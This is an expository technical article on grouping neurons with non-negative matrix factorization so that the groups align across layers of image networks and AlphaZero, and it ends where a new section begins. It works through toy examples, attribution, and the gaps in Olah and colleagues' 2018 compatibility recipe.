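# Aligning neuron groups across the layers of a neural network

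## How one layer's neurons are grouped, and why two layers' groups need not match

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple function to that sum, and passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer. Training sets the weights, so nobody knows in advance what a given neuron will respond to, and interpretability researchers try to find out after training.

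One layer of an image network can have tens of thousands of neurons, which makes single neurons awkward units to study. Many of them fire together, so researchers often summarize a layer by a handful of neuron groups, each a weighted set of neurons that counts as one unit. Most methods group one layer at a time, so the groups in one layer need not match those in the next. But a network builds its later detectors from its earlier ones, and tracing that process requires groups that fit from layer to layer. An aligned factorization groups two or more layers and uses a shared term, a constraint or a matching step to make the groups fit. Researchers have proposed such methods since 2018.

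### One layer as a table of numbers

A convolutional network, a standard design for images, runs the same detectors at every position of the image. Each detector is a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes the activations of one layer as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and one for the channel. A neuron is a single cell of the cube, one channel at one position. In the paper's example network, an image classifier called GoogLeNet, some neurons respond to things people have words for, such as floppy ears or dog snouts, and others respond to a mixture, such as cats and cars.

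Adding up the cube's activations by channel shows that a floppy ear is present but not where it is. Adding them up by position shows where detectors responded but not which ones. Keeping every neuron separate loses no information but leaves far too much to examine. Researchers are therefore interested in groups of neurons that span positions and channels.

To find the groups, we first flatten the cube into an activation matrix $A$. If the layer has $h \times w$ positions and $c$ channels (often 256 or 512 in deep layers), $A$ has $h \cdot w$ rows and $c$ columns. Each row holds every channel's response at one position, and each column holds one channel's response across the image. Flattening discards the layout of the image, so shuffling the rows does not change the groups. For a layer without image positions, the rows are different inputs and the columns are neurons.

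### Non-negative matrix factorization

The usual tool for the next step is non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Given $A$ and a small number $k$, it looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product comes close to $A$:

$$\min_{H \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \lVert A - HW \rVert_F^2$$

The double bars stand for the sum of squared differences over all entries, which is the reconstruction error. Row $j$ of $W$ lists how much each channel belongs to group $j$, and column $j$ of $H$ lists how strongly that group is present at each position. This row and column together form a factor. The product $HW$ reconstructs the activations at each position as a weighted sum of the $k$ groups.

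A common algorithm starts from random positive numbers in $H$ and $W$ and alternates two updates, in which $\circ$ and the fraction bar work entry by entry:

$$H \leftarrow H \circ \frac{A W^\top}{H W W^\top}, \qquad W \leftarrow W \circ \frac{H^\top A}{H^\top H W}$$

Each update multiplies entries by non-negative numbers, so no entry can turn negative. The updates also never increase the error, and they take little compute. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, ran them on more than 6,000 images at once with $k=5$, at under a millisecond per image on a single graphics card.

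Non-negativity suits these networks because many of them use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$, which replaces a negative sum with zero. Every activation is then zero or positive, and zero means that nothing was detected. NMF approximates these activations by adding non-negative parts, so no part can cancel another. Principal component analysis (PCA), the classical alternative, finds the best rank-$k$ approximation with no restriction on signs. Its components generally contain negative entries, so a large amount of one component can cancel part of another, and a reader cannot interpret any component by itself.

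The restriction reduces accuracy slightly. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, compared three ways of finding groups in the penultimate layers of three image classifiers, on ten classes with 16,000 images each. On ResNet50, the relative error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means, a clustering method that assigns each activation vector to exactly one cluster. K-means therefore cannot represent an image as containing two concepts (patterns in the input that groups respond to), whereas NMF can. Olah and colleagues preferred NMF because its groups seemed to them more independent and more meaningful than groups found without the restriction, but they offered this as experience and gave no measurement.

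### Groups for one image and groups for a dataset

Olah and colleagues factorized the activations of a single image. Groups made this way explain only what the network did with that image, and the researchers warn against reusing them on another. Because each image is factorized separately, a group for the dog's ears in one photograph has no counterpart in the next.

Deep Feature Factorization, the method of Collins and colleagues, removes this limit by stacking the activation matrices of several images on top of one another and factorizing the whole stack at once. All the images then share the groups in $W$, while $H$ splits into one heat map per image and group. Collins and colleagues applied this to the deepest convolutional layer of the classifier VGG-19, using small sets of photographs that each shared a common subject. In a set showing a gymnast, with one group, the method highlighted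 most of her body. With two, it separated her midsection from her limbs, with three it distinguished her arms from her legs, and with four it also picked out the beam. Overlap with hand-labelled parts was usually highest with three to five groups. Collins and colleagues note that with $k=1$, the single group may cover the background instead of the object.

They also ran the method on several layers of VGG-19, factorizing each layer separately, and found that the overlap with labelled parts differed clearly from one block of layers to another. The refinement from body to limbs to arms and legs came from raising $k$ within a single layer, so it does not show how one layer builds on another.

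In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied the same technique on a larger scale and encountered that gap. They studied the network of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. Its main trunk has twenty blocks, and each block outputs an 8 × 8 board of squares with 256 channels. For each block, they stacked the activations from 10,000 chess positions into a matrix of 640,000 rows and extracted 36 factors, which gave 720 across all twenty blocks. For a new position, they could hold the groups fixed and solve only for the weights in $H$.

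Some factors in early blocks were easy to interpret. One in the first block tracked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to a given square. Most factors in later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggested that they may have used the wrong number of factors, that activations in later blocks may no longer relate to the squares where they are located, or that some factors may be too complex to understand without looking at earlier layers. They called for methods that relate complex late factors to well-understood early ones, something that factorizing each block separately does not do.

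### Contribution, composition and persistence

Relating groups in different layers requires some measure of contribution. An attribution is an estimate of how much one neuron or group contributed to another, or to the output. In its simplest form it is activation times gradient. For a lower neuron with activation $x$ and an upper neuron with activation $y$,

$$\text{attribution}(x \to y) = x \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

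The gradient is the rate at which $y$ changes with $x$, and multiplying it by $x$ estimates how much the current value of $x$ contributes to $y$. A group's attribution is the sum of its members' attributions, which equals the dot product of the group's activations with the gradient.

Olah and colleagues used this estimate throughout but acknowledged its weaknesses. One neuron's effect can depend on other neurons' activations, in which case no single number describes it. They also had to smooth the gradients of GoogLeNet's pooling steps to avoid noise and checkerboard patterns. Between adjacent layers, however, the mapping is essentially linear, and they considered attribution well founded there. That is mostly right, although a ReLU that sits at zero can still hide an influence, as discussed below.

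"Consistent across layers" can mean two different things. Composition is the case in which several groups of an earlier layer combine into a different, higher-level group of a later layer, as edges and textures might combine into a dog's ear. Persistence is the case in which the same feature is present in several layers. AlphaZero's network shows traces of both. It is a residual network, in which each block adds its own computation $g$ to what it received:

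$$z^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(z^{l-1} + g(z^{l-1})\right)$$

If $g$ adds nothing to a channel, the old value passes through unchanged. McGrath and colleagues followed individual channels at the central square e4 through all twenty blocks and measured which pieces on the board correlated with each activation across 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One channel showed persistence, correlating with a pair of opposing central pawns from the first block to the last. Another correlated first with an opposing bishop in the centre, then with an opposing pawn on e4, and finally with a knight on c3 that attacks e4. Each block had added something new to this channel, which is roughly how composition looks in a single channel. Both examples are hand-picked and rest on correlation.

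Comparing two groups can reveal persistence, because the groups resemble each other. In composition, the parts may not resemble the whole, so detecting it requires examining which groups feed into which.

### A five-neuron example

Take a lower layer of three neurons, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and an upper layer of two, defined by

$$P = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - c), \qquad Q = \mathrm{ReLU}(b + c - 1)$$

So $P$ responds to $a$ in the absence of $c$, and $Q$ responds to $b$ and $c$ together. The data are three inputs:

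| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $P$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the lower layer's matrix, the columns for $a$ and $b$ are identical, so the matrix has rank two and two groups can reproduce it exactly. *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (2012) states that when the number of groups equals the rank, the factors of an exact factorization span the same space as the data. Every row of this matrix gives $a$ and $b$ equal values, so every group must weight them equally. Input 1 contains no $c$, which forces one group to be $a$ and $b$ alone. Input 3 contains only $c$, which forces the other group to be $c$. NMF therefore has one best answer, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c\}$, with zero error.

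But $a$ feeds $P$ and $b$ feeds $Q$, so a diagram of the two layers would show the group $\{a,b\}$ branching to two unrelated upper neurons.

The grouping $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ follows the wiring better, but it doesn't reproduce the activations exactly. A single group for $b$ and $c$ has to raise and lower them in a fixed proportion, so its best reconstruction sets both to ½ on input 1, 1 on input 2 and ½ on input 3. The squared error is ½ on input 1 and ½ on input 3, so the grouping loses 1 of the 6 units of squared activation in the matrix. When the upper layer receives these reconstructed values, $Q$ is still exact because the sum $b + c$ is unchanged, but $P$ drops from 1 to ½ on input 1.

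The next table compares the two groupings. The attributions use the neurons' true activations, summed over the three inputs, with the gradient of a ReLU taken as zero when its pre-activation is zero or below. Removing a group means setting its neurons to zero.

| | $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c\}$ | $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared activation lost | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Attribution to $P$ | $\{a,b\}$: 1; $\{c\}$: 0 | $\{a\}$: 1; $\{b,c\}$: 0 |
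| Attribution to $Q$ | $\{a,b\}$: 1; $\{c\}$: 1 | $\{a\}$: 0; $\{b,c\}$: 2 |
| Without the group containing $a$ | $P$ and $Q$ both silent | $P$ silent, $Q$ unchanged |
| Without the group containing $c$ | $Q$ silent, $P$ also fires on input 2 | $Q$ silent, $P$ also fires on input 2 |

Attribution matches $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ one to one with $P$ and $Q$. The last row shows that the match is imperfect, because neuron $c$ suppresses $P$ on input 2. $P$ is inactive on that input, so its gradient is zero and activation times gradient shows no influence. The suppression appears only when the group is removed.

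Reconstruction error depends only on the lower layer's activations, so NMF returns the same two groups whatever neurons the upper layer contains. If the upper layer had a single neuron computing $a + b$ instead of $P$ and $Q$, for example, the same groups would suit it very well. Whether the groups fit the next layer depends on whether neurons that fire together also have similar outgoing weights.

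A group that merges $a$ and $b$ describes the data perfectly, since the two never differ on these inputs, but it doesn't show how the network makes $P$ and $Q$. Silencing $a$ alone stops $P$ and leaves $Q$ unchanged, so the two neurons are not interchangeable. An input that activated $a$ without $b$ would also distinguish them. In a real layer, neurons can be strongly correlated but are rarely identical. NMF can then merge two of them with only a small error, but the next layer may use the difference lost in the merge to tell two cases apart.

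### The same failure in trained classifiers

There is good evidence that this happens outside toy cases, at least where the later stage is the network's output. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, consider the last hidden layer of an image classifier and the function $h$ that turns its activations into class scores. Write $A'$ for the activations that NMF rebuilds. To a first approximation,

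$$h(A') - h(A) \approx \nabla h \cdot (A' - A)$$

A small difference $A' - A$ can therefore change the scores a lot if it lies in a direction to which $h$ is sensitive, but reconstruction error measures only the size of the difference. In their test, they took images that the classifier ResNet-34 labelled correctly and replaced the activations with the rebuilt ones. With the groups of CRAFT, an established method based on NMF, the classifier still labelled 40% of the "Train" images correctly.

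Their remedy adds a term to the objective that penalizes any change in the predictions:

$$\min_{H \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - HW \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(h(A) \,\Vert\, h(HW)\big)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. On the ImageNet collection of photographs with ResNet-34, the new method's reconstruction error was 0.497, against 0.296 for ICE, another NMF method, while its divergence was 0.220, against 0.359. With the smaller network MobileNetV2 and the COCO collection, the error was 0.166 against 0.111, and the divergence 0.296 against 0.631. In both cases, ICE's groups reproduced the activations more accurately, but the new method's groups better preserved what the network did with them. Compared with CRAFT on MobileNetV2, however, the new method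 had both lower error and lower divergence on all three image collections in the study.

Bhusal and colleagues aligned one layer with the output, which is a simpler target than another layer's groups. They also did not run a study with human readers, so it is not known whether groups that preserve predictions better are also easier to understand.

### Restarts and the number of groups

NMF had a single best answer in the five-neuron example, but it often has several. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) calls a factorization identifiable when every solution is the same apart from the order and scale of the factors, and reviews conditions that guarantee this. One condition, separability, in its usual form requires each factor to appear alone somewhere in the data. In the five-neuron example, $\{a,b\}$ appears alone in input 1 and $\{c\}$ in input 3, so even a unique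 factorization can fit the next layer poorly. When such conditions fail, the groups themselves become partly arbitrary. *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) gives a geometric example in which finding three factors amounts to fitting a triangle between an inner shape and an outer hexagon. Exactly four triangles fit at one size of the inner shape, and infinitely many fit when it is somewhat smaller. Practitioners respond by adding constraints, such as a preference for sparse factors.

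The algorithm can also converge to different factorizations from different random starts. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) reports that factorizations with comparable total error can differ arbitrarily in how well they reproduce any single entry of the matrix. This sensitivity to the starting point varied with the number of groups, $k$, and nearly vanished at some values. The paper calls these values "islands of stability" and hypothesizes that they reflect real structure in the data.

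Changing $k$ can also change the existing groups. Going from four components to five in PCA keeps the first four and adds one, but NMF doesn't guarantee this. *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026), which applies NMF outside neural networks, makes this point when explaining its choice of three components. The gymnast's orderly division into midsection, limbs, arms and legs was therefore a finding about that layer and those photographs. With other images, the groups might have been rearranged each time $k$ changed.

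How large is the problem in practice? For two sets of groups with weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_k$ and $w'_1, \dots, w'_k$, one can pair the groups off in the best possible way and average the similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos\left(w_j, w'_{\pi(j)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, used a measure of this form on DINOv2, a large vision model, with 2,000 concepts and four runs that differed only in their random seed. Two relatives of NMF that allow negative activations, Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF, scored 0.925 and 0.933. A standard sparse autoencoder, which is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, scored 0.542. The ranking reverses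 for reconstruction: the autoencoder accounted for about 90% of the variance, the two factorizations for 67% and 55%. Plain NMF could not take part, since DINOv2's activations are not all positive. In the 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues, which varied the images and not the seed, plain NMF was much more stable than PCA and somewhat less stable than k-means.

Factorizations are fairly repeatable compared with similar methods, but the groups they produce can still vary between runs. If either layer's groups change, the links between the two layers change too, even though the network is the same.

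### Four checks

A grouping of two layers' neurons can be better or worse in four ways, and a gain in one may hide a loss in another.

1. Reconstruction cost: how much more of the activations the grouping loses than an unconstrained factorization with the same number of groups. In the five-neuron example, $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ cost 1 unit in 6.
2. Clean links: whether each group feeds only a few groups of the later layer. A simple score is the share of a group's total attribution, ignoring signs, that goes to its main recipient. It is one half for $\{a,b\}$ and 1 for $\{a\}$.
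3. The effect of ablation: what happens downstream when one removes the group. If the links are real, the later groups it supposedly feeds should change and the others should not.
4. Stability across restarts: whether a new random start yields the same groups and, when there are two layers, the same links.

The ablation check deserves the most weight. A method that uses attribution to choose its groups will tend to score well on clean links because it optimized for them. Ablation can contradict the attribution result, as in the case of $c$'s hidden suppression of $P$. Bhusal and colleagues apply a version of this check to the network's output. They delete groups in order of importance, track how fast accuracy falls, and score each method by the area over the accuracy curve. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, ICE scored 0.484, CRAFT 0.752 and their own method 0.891, where a higher score means that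 the network depended more on the groups the method had ranked highest. Between two hidden layers, the same procedure would record the change in each later group instead of the change in accuracy.

### The baseline of separate factorization

None of this requires an aligned method to begin with. The obvious procedure is to factorize each layer alone and to work out the connections afterwards. Run the same inputs through the network and collect the activation matrices of a lower and an upper layer. Apply NMF to each. Then give every upper group $j$ a score $s_j$, for instance the dot product of its weights with the upper layer's activations, summed over positions. The contribution of lower group $i$ to upper group $j$ is

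$$T_{ij} = \sum_{p} H_{pi} \; W_i \cdot \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial A_p}$$

where $p$ runs over the positions of the lower layer, $A_p$ is the row of activations at position $p$, and $H$ and $W$ are the lower layer's factors. This is activation times gradient, applied to the part of the activations that group $i$ accounts for. Averaged over many inputs, the numbers $T_{ij}$ fill a table with one row per lower group and one column per upper group. The leftover $A - HW$ also influences the upper layer, so an honest table has one more row for what belongs to no group.

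For its number of groups, this baseline has the lowest reconstruction error that NMF can find in each layer. It needs only standard software and works with any network whose gradients can be computed. However, it does not favor groups that make the table readable. In the five-neuron example, NMF splits the upper layer into $P$ and $Q$, and three of the four entries in the table are non-zero. The grouping $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ would have had two non-zero entries, based on the members' own attributions. With 36 groups in each of two layers, as in the AlphaZero study, the table has 1,296 entries, and nothing in the procedure keeps most of them small.

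An aligned method has to improve on the results in that table with the same number of groups and the same inputs, without losing too much reconstruction accuracy. Its links also have to hold up under ablation and with a new random seed. Olah and colleagues proposed the first such method in the same 2018 article. They altered the lower layer's matrix according to the upper layer's groups, then factorized it.

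## Splitting activations by the later group they feed

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is mostly about interfaces that show people what GoogLeNet did with a single photograph. One interface presents neuron groups in a Sankey diagram, in which bands connect items and wider bands represent larger flows. Groups from separately factorized layers work poorly in such a diagram because any group may be connected to many groups in other layers.

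Olah and colleagues therefore wanted "compatible" factorizations, in which the groups of earlier layers "naturally compose into the groups of later layers". They describe their method in four sentences, and add that they are not confident it is the best formalization and would not be surprised if later work replaced it.

### The recipe

Most factorization software accepts a matrix and minimizes the squared error of its reconstruction, with no option for a second goal. Olah and colleagues got around this by changing the matrix. In the notation of the previous section, with $A_{pd}$ for the activation of channel $d$ at position $p$, the steps are:

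1. Choose $N$ groups in the later layer, for instance with ordinary non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), and hold them fixed.
2. For every neuron in the earlier layer, compute its attribution to each later group. With $s_j$ as the score of later group $j$, this is

$$r_{pd,j} = A_{pd} \cdot \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial A_{pd}}$$

3. Split each activation into $N$ entries, in proportion to the absolute values of those attributions:

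$$B_{p,(d,j)} = A_{pd} \cdot \frac{|r_{pd,j}|}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} |r_{pd,m}|}$$

4. Factorize the widened matrix $B$ with NMF, giving $B \approx HV$.
5. In each row of $V$, add up the $N$ entries that belong to the same channel. The sums form $W$, the groups of the original channels.

If the earlier layer has 196 positions and 500 channels, and the later layer has six groups, the matrix grows from 500 columns to 3,000 and keeps its 196 rows, which is still small for NMF. The recipe doesn't define the score $s_j$, but the one from the separate-factorization baseline is adequate.

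Two properties follow from the formulas. The activation $A_{pd}$ appears in every term of the fraction in step 3 and cancels, so the shares depend only on the gradients. Attribution and plain gradient would give the same split. Also, the $N$ entries of a neuron add up to its original activation, so every entry of $A - HW$ is the sum of $N$ entries of $B - HV$, and therefore

$$\lVert A - HW \rVert_F^2 \;\le\; N \, \lVert B - HV \rVert_F^2$$

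A close fit to the widened matrix guarantees a reasonably close fit to the original matrix, but usually not the closest one possible with that number of groups, because NMF minimized the error on the widened matrix.

### Two channels at two positions

Take an earlier layer with two channels, whose activations are 2 and 1 at both of two positions. Suppose that everything at the first position feeds only later group 1 and everything at the second feeds only later group 2. The original and widened matrices are

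$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first two columns of $B$ hold the first channel's contributions to groups 1 and 2, and the last two columns hold the second channel's.

The rows of $A$ are identical, so one group with weights (2, 1) reproduces it exactly. The rows of $B$ share no non-zero column, so an exact factorization needs two groups, $(2,0,1,0)$ at the first position and $(0,2,0,1)$ at the second. Adding up the duplicated entries turns both into (2, 1), so the single group in $A$ has become two groups in $B$ with the same channels in different places.

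Suppose both channels respond to fur, and the photograph shows a dog at the first position and a cat at the second. Ordinary NMF finds one fur group with two bands, one to the dog's head and one to the cat's head. The widened matrix yields separate groups for dog fur and cat fur, with one band each. This is useful if the reader wants to know how the network identified the dog. However, the groups' channel weights no longer distinguish them, so the reader also needs their heat maps.

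The extra group counts toward the fixed number of groups. With only one group, the best factorization of $B$ loses 5 of its 10 units of squared activation, while ordinary NMF loses nothing on $A$. In a real layer with six groups, splitting fur into two leaves four groups for everything else instead of five.

It makes sense to let the same channels count differently at different positions, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they serve several unrelated features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the weights between units as their direct effects on one another in every context, but which feature a polysemantic neuron serves depends on the context. A split computed separately at each position can follow these changes, unlike a fixed group of channels.

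### Neurons that always fire together

The two-channel example works because each channel's destination changes between the two positions. The recipe has much less effect when destinations stay the same, as they do in the case that first made separate factorization look bad.

In the five-neuron example, $a$ and $b$ had identical activations on all three inputs, but $a$ fed the upper neuron $P$ and $b$ fed $Q$. If we treat the three inputs as three positions and assume for now that the shares follow the weights, then $a$ always goes to $P$, $b$ always goes to $Q$, and $c$ divides evenly between them. The widened matrix then contains the old column for $a$ under "$a$ to $P$", the old column for $b$ under "$b$ to $Q$", half of $c$'s column twice, and two columns of zeros. The nonzero columns for $a$ and $b$ are still identical, so NMF again returns $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c\}$ with zero error, and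 $\{a,b\}$ still feeds two unrelated neurons.

This holds generally. If channel $d$ sends the same share $\sigma_{dj}$ to later group $j$ at every position, the error that NMF minimizes on the widened matrix reduces to

$$\sum_d \Big( \sum_j \sigma_{dj}^2 \Big) \, \lVert A_{\cdot d} - (HW)_{\cdot d} \rVert^2$$

where the dot in the subscript denotes a whole column. This is ordinary NMF with a weight on each channel. A channel that feeds a single later group has weight 1, and a channel that feeds all $N$ equally has weight $1/N$. Nothing in the expression rewards a grouping that keeps channels with different destinations apart.

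The recipe therefore distinguishes positions by which later groups their activity feeds, but it doesn't separate two channels that fire together and feed different groups. Olah and colleagues note that the factorization tends to create separate factors when the same channel has different attributions in different places. They do not discuss the failure to separate channels that fire together, which is arguably more important for composition.

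How much destinations vary in a real network depends partly on the score. A convolution applies the same weights at every position. If the step to the later layer were exactly linear, and the score summed the later group's activity over the whole image, a channel's gradient would be the same everywhere except near the edges, and the formula above would apply. With this summed score, any other variation would come from pooling or from rectified linear units (ReLUs) that are active in some places and inactive in others. A score that counts a later group only where it is present would make the gradient vary even for a linear step. The recipe doesn't define this detail, which has a large effect on what it finds.

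### Neurons that feed nothing, and neurons that suppress

Step 3 divides by the sum of a neuron's absolute attributions. That sum can be zero, and Olah and colleagues give no rule for this case. Zero sums aren't rare. In the five-neuron example with its true gradients, the sum is zero for three of the six non-zero activations: $b$ on the first input, $a$ on the second and $c$ on the third. This happens because each of them feeds only upper neurons that are inactive on that input.

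One could drop such activations from the widened matrix, or put them in an additional column for activity that feeds nothing. With two groups, the choice changes the result completely:

| Treatment of activations without attribution | Groups found | Squared activation lost | Lost after refitting $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Put them in an additional column | $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$ | 1 of 6 | ⅔ of 6 |

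The last column shows the result of keeping the groups and solving again for how strongly each is present in the original activations. Dropping the activations produces the grouping that follows the wiring, with the same drawback as in the previous section. Keeping them produces two overlapping groups that both mix $a$ with $b$. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between the two, so two reasonable people could get different diagrams from the same network.

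Negative attributions cause a different problem. NMF needs non-negative entries, so the recipe uses absolute values. Suppose a neuron with activation 2 has attributions of −3 to group 1 and +1 to group 2. The recipe assigns 1.5 of the activation to group 1 and 0.5 to group 2, so most of it goes to the group that the neuron suppresses, as if the neuron had helped to produce that group.

The code released with the article includes a run that sorts one GoogLeNet layer's activations on a photograph of a dog and a cat into six groups and computes each group's attribution to the classes "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". Six of the twelve attributions are negative. One group has −2.12 for the Labrador and +0.77 for the cat, so a split by absolute value would assign 73% of the group to the Labrador, even though it counts against that class. Another group has −1.20 and −1.98, so the same rule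 would assign 38% of it to the Labrador and 62% to the cat, even though it counts against both. These attributions are totals for groups and output classes, whereas the recipe works with single neurons and hidden groups, but inhibition is common between hidden layers too. For example, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes detectors in GoogLeNet that fine patterns usually excite on one side and inhibit on the other.

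An easy fix is to give each later group two entries, one for support and one for suppression. The neuron in the example would then contribute 1.5 to "suppresses group 1" and 0.5 to "supports group 2". The entries remain non-negative and still add up to 2, but the number of columns doubles. *Understanding RL Vision*, a later paper on a game-playing network, shows positive and negative attribution in separate pictures, although it does not use the two signs to form the groups.

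### Is attribution between adjacent layers reliable?

The split relies on attributions, which become ambiguous when one neuron's effect depends on other neurons. Olah and colleagues call attribution "path-dependent" when the result depends on the route the inputs take to their current values.

For example, the upper neuron $Q = \mathrm{ReLU}(b + c - 1)$ is 1 on the second input, where $b$ and $c$ are both 1. If we start with both at 0 and raise $b$ first, $Q$ stays at 0 until we raise $c$, so $c$ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, $b$ gets all the credit. Activation times gradient gives each of them 1, for a total of 2, although the output is only 1.

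Olah and colleagues dismiss this problem for adjacent layers because the mapping between them is essentially linear, though they allow for "technicalities about correlated inputs". For layers further apart, they rely on their experience that attribution from high-level features to the output had been much more consistent than attribution from the output back to the input, and they did not believe that path dependence dominated.

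This seems too confident as stated, because $b$, $c$ and $Q$ are in adjacent layers, and a single ReLU is enough to make credit ambiguous. But the recipe needs only the ratio of a neuron's gradients to different later groups, and those gradients are the weights when the later neurons are active. The argument is much weaker for neurons near or below their threshold, where a small change in input could switch a connection on.

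It is also not always clear which layers of GoogLeNet to treat as adjacent, because some are bottleneck layers, which squeeze many channels into a few before a large convolution. Voss and colleagues often found it more helpful to skip these layers and connect the wider layers on either side, because compressing so much information makes the bottleneck channels polysemantic. The connection then passes through more than one ReLU.

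Voss and colleagues also give a case in which ignoring ReLUs leads to a wrong answer. Some GoogLeNet channels detect boundaries between fine and coarse patterns in either direction, by combining detectors for fine-to-coarse changes with detectors for coarse-to-fine ones. A fine pattern excites one kind of detector and inhibits the other. When Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights through both steps as if the network were linear, these two effects cancelled. The boundary detector therefore appeared not to depend on a fine-pattern neuron two layers back, even though that neuron strongly affects its inputs. One remedy they suggest is to use the gradient for a particular example. The 2018 recipe already does this, since it uses the gradients for a single image.

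### Other things to factorize

Widening the activation matrix is one way to decide what a group should capture. Olah and colleagues describe three others. Groups can be chosen to reproduce the activations, which show what the network detected; the gradients, which show what would change its behavior; or the attributions, which show what caused its present behavior. One can also balance the three.

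A neuron that fires strongly but has no effect on anything later matters a great deal in the factorization of activations, but not at all in those of gradients and attributions. A silent neuron that would have a large effect if it fired appears only in the gradients. Gradients and attributions can be negative, so plain NMF can't factorize them without some way to handle the signs.

Voss and colleagues later tried something close to the gradient option by factorizing the weights. They used the excitatory and inhibitory connections from an early GoogLeNet layer to six detectors of high-low frequency boundaries, and found that two factors explained much of what the six detectors respond to. One factor consisted of early neurons that respond to fine patterns, the other of early neurons that respond to coarse ones. This method groups the earlier neurons by their connections to the later ones,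 whether or not the earlier neurons fire together.

This works on the five-neuron example, where the widened matrix failed. Neuron $a$ excites only $P$, while $b$ and $c$ excite only $Q$. Factorizing the excitatory weights with $k=2$ gives the groups $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ exactly. The result leaves out $c$'s inhibition of $P$, which would need its own table, and doesn't show which neurons were active on a given image.

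Voss and colleagues also describe drawbacks. A factor can itself be polysemantic. For a boundary detector, for example, the basic version of the method puts the detectors for both directions of change into one factor. Factors also don't line up with the activation functions, because a ReLU acts on each neuron rather than on a weighted group of them. And if every neuron under study has its own set of factors, it is hard to assemble a picture of the whole model. This last problem applies equally to groups computed separately for each photograph.

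### One image, and one layer first

The compatible groups, like the article's single-layer groups, apply to only one image, but the algebra doesn't require this. The two positions in the two-channel example could come from different photographs without changing the calculation. Stacking many images before widening the matrix would give groups that apply to all of them, with the later groups also computed from the whole stack. *Understanding RL Vision* applies ordinary NMF to a stack of a few thousand video game frames, but to one hidden layer at a time and without a compatibility step.

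The order of the layers causes a problem that is harder to avoid. The recipe fixes the later groups and adapts the earlier ones to them, so any fault in the later groups carries over. If the upper layer of the five-neuron example were a single group containing both $P$ and $Q$, then $N$ would be 1, every activation would keep its one entry, and the widened matrix would be identical to the original. The earlier groups would then not reflect the different destinations of $a$ and $b$, because $P$ and $Q$ would already be in the same group.

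To diagram several layers, one would start at the top and work down, adapting each layer to the one above it. A new random start for the top layer could then change the groups in every layer below. Information only passes downward, so the upper groups never change to fit a clean division in a lower layer.

### The released code and the missing test

Google released interactive notebooks for reproducing the visualizations when it announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The neuron-group notebook factorizes a single layer with ordinary NMF and computes attributions only from those groups to output classes. It doesn't use a later hidden layer, split the activations or widen the matrix. A second notebook, *Activation Grids*, uses NMF to divide 196 positions into six groups so that the pictures for similar positions can share parameters and look coherent. Neither notebook implements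 the compatibility step, so readers have to rely on the four-sentence description, which has gaps.

The article also does not test the alignment quantitatively. It does not report how much the split reduces reconstruction accuracy, how concentrated the links become, or whether the same groups reappear after a restart. Its discussion of trustworthiness covers whether neurons have consistent meanings and whether attribution makes sense, but not the factorizations. It would have been easy to run a comparison with separately factorized layers, using the same image and number of groups.

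Testing by intervention is more work, but *Understanding RL Vision* shows that it is feasible for groups in one layer. The paper studies a network that learned by trial and error to play CoinRun, a platform game with hazards such as buzzsaws and moving enemies. The researchers identified a buzzsaw feature with NMF and attribution, then edited the network's weights by hand so that it could no longer use that feature. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature did what the attribution had suggested. The network also had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, since 32.20% of levels ended in a buzzsaw collision when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network.

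## Factorizing all layers with one shared set of factors

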